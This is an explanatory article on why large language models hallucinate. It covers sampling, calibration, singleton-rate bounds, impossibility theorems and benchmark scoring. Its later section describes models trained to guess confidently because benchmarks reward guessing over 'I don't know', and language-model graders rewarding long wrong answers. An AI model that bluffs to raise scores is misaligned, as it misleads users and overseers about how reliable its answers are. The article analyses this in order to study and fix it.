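# Why large language models are mostly reliable but not completely reliable

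## What "completely reliable" means for a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People ask them for facts, software, summaries, and medical and legal advice. Most of the answers are right, but a minority are false, and the false ones tend to read just like the true ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged" because they do very well on difficult tests but still fail at some basic tasks.

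Whether a language model could be completely reliable depends a good deal on what the phrase means. Some definitions can be met by a machine that nobody would want. No machine can meet certain others, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

### How a model learns and how it answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are chunks often a few letters long. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

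Pretraining is the stage in which the model acquires these probabilities. Developers feed it an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge, since predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some chemistry. But as OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the training text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels for true and false. The likely continuation is usually also the true one, but when they differ, pretraining favours the likely one. The next section gives a proof that base models will state some falsehoods even if their training text contains none.

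A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check on whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Post-training removes many of the base model's errors, but it does not change the underlying operation. The model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* puts it.

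The system produces an answer by sampling, which means it draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the system always picks the most probable token. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right year for some event and 30% to a wrong one. At a temperature of one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, about three in ten users who ask the same question will get the wrong year.

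Even at temperature zero, a language model can produce different texts from the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The variation arose because a server handles many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the difference is occasionally enough to change which token the model picks. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

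The variation in Feynman's birthplace did no harm because both versions are true, but variation can do harm in models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early on may change the rest of the chain of thought and whether the final answer is right.

### Accuracy, consistency, calibration and reliability

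Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. On the rest, the model may answer wrongly or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says "I don't know". Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the wrong-answer rate, which is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate, only 24% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

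Consistency means giving the same answer each time, whether or not it is true. A model that gives the same wrong date for a treaty in all of a hundred attempts is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring consistency by running each task several times and giving it a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three runs in five. Two systems with 60% accuracy can therefore score very differently, if one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks while the other succeeds on three runs in five on every task. The first system is much easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and avoid using it for them.

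Requiring a model to repeat its exact wording is stricter than requiring it to be right, or wrong in the same way, each time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models the same questions under different sampling settings. The texts matched exactly only 34% of the time, but the researchers classified the responses the same way, by whether and how they were wrong, 85% of the time.

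Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of averages, so it can be useless for judging a single answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks what the paper calls discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help pick out the wrong answers.

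Reliability is the broadest of these concepts. In engineering, it means the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They hold that an average benchmark score measures capability but does not establish reliability. They also apply such claims to the whole system around the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed.

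Rabanser and colleagues point out that the engineering definition currently fits language models rather poorly. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, nobody can list in advance the requests a model will get, and the software and data around it keep changing. A workable substitute is to define reliability as how dependably a system gives correct output over repeated attempts, varied wording and the full range of requests in its stated use. The stated use matters a lot because a model might be very reliable for translating menus but unreliable for translating contracts.

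A model that was always right would also be consistent and could safely express full confidence, so reliability would add nothing to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. The distinction matters even for a model with 99% accuracy. It might have a 1% chance of failing on each question, or it might fail every time on one kind of question that makes up 1% of the test. In the second case, a person whose work consists of that kind of question would always get a wrong answer.

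### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Gibberish does not qualify, and neither does a wrong guess that the model marks as a guess. Not all researchers use this definition. Kim and colleagues reviewed text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four reported having done so in their own work. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite different things.

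A hallucination can contradict the user's prompt, which researchers call an intrinsic error, or it can contradict the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example of an intrinsic error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question has only one. Part of the trouble is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters are not directly in its input. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

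They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. This error is extrinsic: it contradicts the world, and nothing in the prompt could expose it. The difference matters for remedies. More careful reasoning fixes the letter count, but no amount of reasoning will produce a birthday that was never in the training text. (Both tests date from May 2025, so they illustrate kinds of error and do not measure current models.)

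### Counting errors in nines

Engineers often express high reliability in nines: 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three and 99.999% is five. These small differences in percentage make a large difference at scale. A service that gives a million answers a day will give 10,000 wrong ones at 99%, 1,000 at 99.9% and 10 at 99.999%. Each additional nine removes 90% of the remaining errors.

A reliability figure such as 99% means little without a unit. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For a language model, the unit might be a claim, an answer, a conversation or a day's work. If an answer makes 20 factual claims, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%. About 18% of such answers would therefore contain at least one error.

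| Chance that each claim is true | Wrong answers per million, one claim each | Answers with an error per million, 20 independent claims each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | about 182,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | about 19,800 |
| 99.99% | 100 | about 2,000 |
| 99.999% | 10 | about 200 |

Working backwards, if 99% of such answers are to be free of error, each claim needs to be true about 99.95% of the time.

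The independence assumption may well be wrong. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely false, only 1% of answers would contain an error. If no answer contained more than one error, the figure would be 20%. Evidence on which is closer to the truth comes later. Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as an invented one. They acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of error in long answers.

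### Three goals

People who ask for a completely reliable model may want any of three things:

- No errors at all: the system never states a falsehood.
- Errors rare enough for a stated use: the system fails sometimes, but less often than the use can tolerate.
- No unflagged errors: the system may be wrong, but never without warning the reader that it might be.

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, and therefore no unflagged ones, but its accuracy would be zero and it would fail in any use where people need answers. Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour, but they have in mind a system that has detected a gap in its reasoning or support, not one that declines to name the capital of France.

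The other machine, described by Kalai and colleagues, combines a calculator with a small table of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is correct, the machine makes no errors, and it is useful within its narrow range. As a general assistant, it is nearly as bad as the machine that always declines. Kalai and colleagues use it to argue against the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and they are right that a system can avoid them. But this machine does so by sacrificing coverage, the share of questions that a system attempts to answer. Combining few errors with wide coverage is harder, and no system can answer every question without error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the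 work, notes that some real questions will stay unanswerable, such as those about birthdays that no source lists.

Engineers aim to make errors rare enough for a stated use, which is probably the standard most buyers need. Rabanser and colleagues observe, for example, that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a helpful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. On evidence up to December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing techniques could reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

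A seemingly more modest goal is for a model to make no unflagged errors, and Yona and colleagues argue for something close to it. If a hallucination is a confident error, then a wrong answer with a proper hedge is only a hypothesis for the reader to consider. But a model could meet this goal by adding "I may be wrong" to every sentence, which would tell the reader nothing. Flags are useful only if they fall mostly on wrong answers, which requires discrimination, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model starts with 25% of its answers wrong and withholds those with the lowest confidence. Reducing the error rate to 5% this way also withholds 52% of its correct answers.

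Yona and colleagues propose keeping doubtful answers and wording them as doubtful, which is better than withholding them because the correct ones are not lost. But this does not help when a model's internal signals show full confidence and the answer is false. They call these errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them, so some unflagged errors would remain even if every hedge matched the model's internal confidence.

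A general assistant attempts nearly everything, so it cannot use the easy solutions. That leaves three questions: why its error rate is so hard to bring near zero, why rare failures persist in a system that covers every subject, and why a good average may mislead an expert who works in only one subject.

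## Facts that follow no pattern

A general assistant's error rate is hard to bring near zero partly because people ask about facts that nobody could work out, such as a stranger's birthday or the docket number of a court case. People and language models can learn such facts only by coming across them.

A fact is arbitrary if no rule connects it to anything else the learner has seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned to compare numbers will get that inequality right even if it never appeared in the training text. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that someone named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Some facts are only partly arbitrary. For example, courts usually number cases in order of filing, so a case's filing date narrows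 down its docket number but doesn't determine it.

Arbitrary facts set a minimum error rate for a base model, and a developer can estimate that minimum just by counting facts in the training text.

### Estimating what a sample leaves out

The missing mass of a sample from a large population is the probability that the next draw will be something not already in the sample. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953.

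For example, ten sentences drawn at random from a large body of text might each give one person's birthday. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and Okafor, Lindqvist and Baptiste get one each. Three of the ten sentences are about someone who appears only once, so there is an estimated 30% chance that the next sentence from the same source will be about somebody new.

We can see why this works by removing one of the ten sentences at a time and checking whether its subject appears in the other nine. Einstein and Curie do, but Okafor, Lindqvist and Baptiste do not. So three of the ten sentences would be news to someone who had read only the other nine, and the chance that an eleventh sentence is news to someone who has read all ten should also be about three in ten.

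The estimate is very rough with ten sentences. With 100 million sentences, it has a 99% probability of being within about 0.06 percentage points of the true missing mass, according to a standard bound that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

For a language model, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. (Some papers call such facts "monofacts".) A fact can appear only once even in a copy of most of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, the web is full of things like the minutes of public meetings, whose contents nobody repeats. They add that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. The section on rare cases discusses how quickly the missing mass shrinks with more data.

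### From missing facts to false statements

A base model learns to imitate its training text, including how often that text mentions obscure people. Suppose 30% of birthday sentences in ordinary text state a birthday that the model never saw. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of the birthday sentences it writes will also state birthdays it never saw. Nothing in its training text shows which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

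Kalai and Vempala trace errors about facts that follow no pattern to a conflict between predicting text and generating it. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about who ate what, most of those sentences will be plausible but false.

Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

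hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The third term is negligible when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the last is negligible when the training set is large. That leaves the singleton rate minus the miscalibration. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies of statements.

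The bound applies separately to different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunch state something that appears only once, a calibrated model should get about half of its lunch posts wrong. Few references to published articles appear only once, because even an article that nobody cites tends to be listed on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that statistics don't require a model to invent references. When a model invents one anyway, they suggest, the cause may be something else, such as too little capacity to store all the titles.

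### Generating valid text is at least as hard as judging it

That theorem applies to a narrow setting, with no prompts, no option of saying "I don't know", and at most one fact per document. Kalai and colleagues removed the first two restrictions in 2025 and extended the argument to all kinds of errors. They showed that a base model can also be used to judge whether a text is valid. If every possible method of judging validity does badly on some task, a base model must also do badly at generating text for that task.

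Their setup divides all plausible strings into a set *V* of valid strings and a set *E* of errors, which contain |*V*| and |*E*| strings. The training distribution assigns each string a probability *p*, which is zero for errors. The base model assigns each string its own probability *p̂*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to strings in *E*.

In the judging task, a coin toss determines which kind of string the judge sees. On heads, the string comes from the training distribution and is valid. On tails, it is an error picked at random, with every error equally likely. The judge must say whether the string is valid. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"), is the share of strings it gets wrong, which is half for a judge that guesses blindly.

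To turn the base model into a judge, declare a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise. The theorem then relates the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those strings.

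The proof is short. The judge can make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts an error. Any particular error turns up in the judging task with probability 1/(2|*E*|), so accepting it adds that much to err_iiv. But the judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, which adds more than twice as much to err.
- It rejects a valid string. Suppose the valid strings below the threshold have a total probability of *q* in the training distribution. Rejecting them adds *q*/2 to err_iiv. The model gives everything below the threshold a total probability within δ of *q*. Valid strings can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *q* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must sit on errors.

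Adding the two contributions gives the inequality. With birthdays, the term |*V*|/|*E*| is small because wrong dates far outnumber right ones.

### Why δ is small after pretraining

The inequality would mean little if δ were large, but pretraining usually prevents this. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log *p̂* over the training text, so a model's loss is higher when it gives low probability to text that occurs there.

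Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on strings above the threshold, while the training distribution puts only 70% there. Then δ is 0.1. Multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by a number slightly below one, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one again, lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss initially changes at a rate exactly δ in size. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind can still lower the loss. Training that has run until no small change helps should therefore leave δ close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

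A small δ is a weak requirement, because a useless model that gives every string the same probability meets it perfectly. As evidence that base models are calibrated, the paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. But these plots measure confidence in options A to D, not δ, so they support the premise only indirectly.

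The reduction covers anything that makes validity hard to judge, including a model of the wrong kind, and not only arbitrary facts. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them, and its error rate over the pair is at least one half. A better model removes this error but doesn't help with arbitrary facts.

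### The singleton bound

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text sometimes gives the right answer and otherwise gives "I don't know". Write *N* for the number of training examples, sr for the singleton rate and min|*E*| for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Whatever the learning algorithm, with at least 99% probability:

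err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative by chance.

For birthdays, suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and there are 100 million training examples. Each question has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. The bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. A well-calibrated base model, for which δ is small, would answer at least about 18% of birthday questions with a wrong date.

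The paper also proves an upper bound on the error rate of an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training text. On a question whose answer it has not seen, the algorithm outputs "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, again with 99% probability. The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 0.20 and a δ of zero.

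| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Maximum error rate of the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With enough data the two meet, so the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do on such facts.

The memorising algorithm gets every singleton right. It makes errors only on people whose birthdays it never saw, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often such people will come up. A real model may also fail to retain some facts that it saw once, which would add to the errors. The 18% does not apply to each person equally. The theorem assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, where Einstein comes up far more often than Lindqvist, and a model can be relied on to get Einstein's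 birthday right.

### How well the premises hold

The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, but this does not weaken the argument, because models also repeat those errors, so real error rates should be higher than the bound.

The independence assumption is much more open to challenge. Twins share a birthday, a person's first name hints at their decade of birth, and a docket number often contains the year. A model that picks up such clues will beat chance on facts it has never seen, so the bound will overstate its errors. Kalai and Vempala partly account for this by allowing some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but the bound weakens as the probabilities vary more. The bound also needs many wrong answers per question. For a true-or-false question, min|*E*| is 1, so the second term alone subtracts 2 and makes the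 bound negative. The 2025 paper's separate theorem for multiple choice depends on how well the model family can separate right answers from wrong ones.

It is reasonable to assume that a base model is calibrated, but this is a poor assumption for the assistants people use, because post-training optimises something other than cross-entropy. The 18% figure is therefore not a forecast for any deployed assistant.

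The singleton bound also assumes that the system's only information comes from its *N* training examples. A search tool breaks that assumption because a birthday missing from the training text may be on a web page the system can open. Kalai and Vempala note that their analysis even supports using a database compiled from the training text to look up facts, such as article titles, that a model saw several times and still gets wrong.

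### Experiments with singleton facts

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the facts that appear in it only once. Miao and Kearns therefore built their own training sets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and controlled how often each fact appeared.

They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 such facts, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted a generated list as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true ones. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate,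 because miscalibration also rose.

The theorem also suggests that making a model less calibrated could lower its hallucination rate, since the floor is the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Miao and Kearns tried this by counting some training examples twice. With 5,000 training examples, repeating 312 of them (about 6%) halved hallucination in some cases. When they repeated the whole training set, the effect vanished, as expected, because the proportions were the same as before any repetition.

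They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes each. They trained the smallest, T5-Small, on a set with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose. They favour the explanation that repetition moves probability onto facts the model has learned well, so the model samples less often from the uncertain ones.

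The 40% reduction was in hallucination during free writing, so it is not good evidence of a 40% cut in wrong answers. In free writing, a model can do better simply by sticking to familiar subjects such as Einstein, which does not help a user who asks about Lindqvist. The researchers measured prompted recall separately, with openings such as "[Name]'s birthday is", and found that repetition brought almost no improvement. Error on prompted recall levelled off, whereas under ordinary training it kept falling slowly.

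The timing of the repetition also mattered. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it in them by 8–10% but made little difference to the T5 models. Repeating facts both early and late helped none of the models. The 8–10% figure is probably the more relevant one because GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, though all four models are tiny by current standards. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may output the repeated facts where they don't belong.

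Overall, the experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination quite well. The evidence for deliberate miscalibration as a remedy is weaker.

### Statements that go beyond the training text

Even if a little miscalibration reduces hallucination, giving up calibration altogether would not eliminate it unless the model also stopped producing anything new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove this under most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions.

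A model's innovation rate is the total probability that it gives to statements absent from its training data. Since the training data contain only truths, every false statement is absent from them, and a model that never innovates never hallucinates. The converse requires further assumptions. Suppose that the world contains at most *K* true statements, that |*U*| statements are absent from the training data, and that each of these is equally likely to be true. Then each is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|. If there are a million truths and a billion unseen statements, there is at least a 99.9% chance that a model that gives any probability to unseen statements gives some to a false one. There is also at least a 99% chance that nine-tenths or more of its innovation rate falls on false statements. These bounds hold whether or not the model is calibrated.

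Without an extra assumption about probabilities, the earlier bound contained a term that grew with the size of the training set. It therefore guaranteed nothing for a very large training set, which left some hope that enough text would solve the problem. The bound by Das and Srivastava has no such term, so it also applies to very large training sets. When they restate it in terms of missing mass, however, it shrinks by a factor of *K* + 1. With a million truths, that leaves about a millionth of the missing mass, which is of little practical interest.

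The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is roughly true of birthdays but far from true of arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it never saw, which also counts as innovation. The theorem therefore applies only where the model has learned nothing that separates new truths from new falsehoods. It does not show that every model must either repeat its training text or make things up.

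Das and Srivastava tested how well the link holds when that assumption fails. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then judged, alongside four language models, whether each generated text could be a review. The share judged not to be a review closely tracked the share of new texts. But a text that could not pass for a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so the test is weak evidence about the hallucinations users encounter.

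### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The best-known argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, and they count any other answer as a hallucination.

The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose we number all the models in some family 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way. We can then define a world in which the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question *i* instead differs from the answers of all the models from 0 to *i*, every model is wrong infinitely often. This holds regardless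 of the models' architecture, training data or prompting.

The proof relies on a world constructed to make the models fail. In the stronger construction, model 5 is wrong about every question from number 5 onwards, which is not much like the world people ask about. The theorem also covers the previous section's machine, made of a calculator and a small table of answers, but only because in some possible world the right answer to "3 + 8" is not 11.

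Xu and colleagues also list real problems, such as deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. No program can do this in every case, so an assistant that always answers such questions must sometimes be wrong. They accept, though, that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a system that gets information about the right answers from an outside source, such as a database. The theorem also does not show how often a deployed assistant will err.

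Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it slightly. They also prove that for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, there is a learning algorithm whose hallucination probability falls as low as one likes, given enough correct training data. Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can still hardly ever come up. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. There are infinitely many questions from number 21 onwards, but together they make up about one in a million requests.

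This is less comforting than it sounds, because the algorithm in the proof memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for everything else. Its training data must therefore include nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask, and an alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 10^28 strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that without assumptions about language no algorithm could do much better in the worst case, but they don't suggest that real models need so much data. They conclude that an assistant's hallucinations should be blamed on its data or its algorithm, not on the diagonal argument. That seems right, and it fits well with the singleton bound, which is a result about limited data.

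*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets probabilities aside and studies what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. An adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from an infinite list of candidates, then reveals its strings one at a time. The learner must eventually produce only new valid strings, without ever being told whether it was right. Theorists have known since the 1960s that a learner generally can't work out which language the adversary picked, but the paper proves that the learner can still always reach the point of generating only valid strings.

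A learner that avoids invalid strings in this way may also miss many valid ones. Suppose one candidate language contains all strings, another contains only strings of even length, and every string so far has been even. A cautious learner can go on producing even strings, which are valid either way, but if the true language is the larger one, it misses every string of odd length. With infinitely many candidates, the learner may have to keep limiting itself to an ever smaller share of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for most collections of languages, no learner in a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, can both avoid invalid strings and cover all the valid ones.

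A deployed assistant doesn't need to be able to state every truth, so it can give up some breadth without much loss. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner that also sees strings labelled invalid can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of languages. They suggest that feedback in post-training may provide such labels. But feedback on a finite number of answers won't teach a model the birthday of someone mentioned in neither the training text nor the feedback.

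In response to claims that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues argue that this holds only for base models. A system can always abstain, and the bound then constrains its calibration. In the birthday example, err can be zero only if δ is at least 0.18. Post-training can produce a gap of that size by moving probability from dates to "I don't know". It can't move that probability to the right dates, because the model can't identify them.

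## Guessing and admitting ignorance

Post-training could in principle replace every invented birthday with "I don't know", but assistants still invent some. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the field grades its models. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, who does best by never leaving an answer blank.

### The argument from grading

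The argument has three premises:

1. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know".
2. Under that rule, a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and on average it scores better.
3. Developers train and choose their models to do well on those benchmarks.

If all three hold, post-training will leave guessing in place and may even encourage it.

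If a correct answer scores one point and both wrong answers and abstentions score zero, a model's best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Whatever the model believes, at least one of the finitely many plausible responses is right, so at least one must have some chance of being right, and its expected score is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers can expect to score about one point and give 364 wrong answers, while a model that admits it knows none of them scores zero.

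On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, given in the first section, a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Some, such as the multiple-choice science test GPQA, don't offer it as an option. Eight of the ten come from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two are SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

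The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. So even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer. Language models used as graders can also reward bluffing directly, because they sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics.

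Ten benchmarks is a small sample. The researchers chose them for their influence, which seems fair because the argument is about influential tests. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and a few do credit uncertainty. In its test of social bias, for example, "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

The main evidence that developers care about these scores is that they advertise them. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among others. The results table Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4 in late 2026 started with two composite indices, followed by coding tests.

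Kalai and colleagues doubt that a good hallucination test would be enough to stop models from guessing. They compare guessing with starting too many replies with "Certainly". A single test for that word is enough to correct the habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Dropping guesses lowers the score on nearly every other test, which offsets the gain on a single hallucination benchmark.

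### Stating the price of an error

They propose changing existing benchmarks so that each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). On average, the model therefore gains by answering when *p* is above the threshold *t* and loses by answering when *p* is below it.

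| Threshold *t* | Penalty per error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

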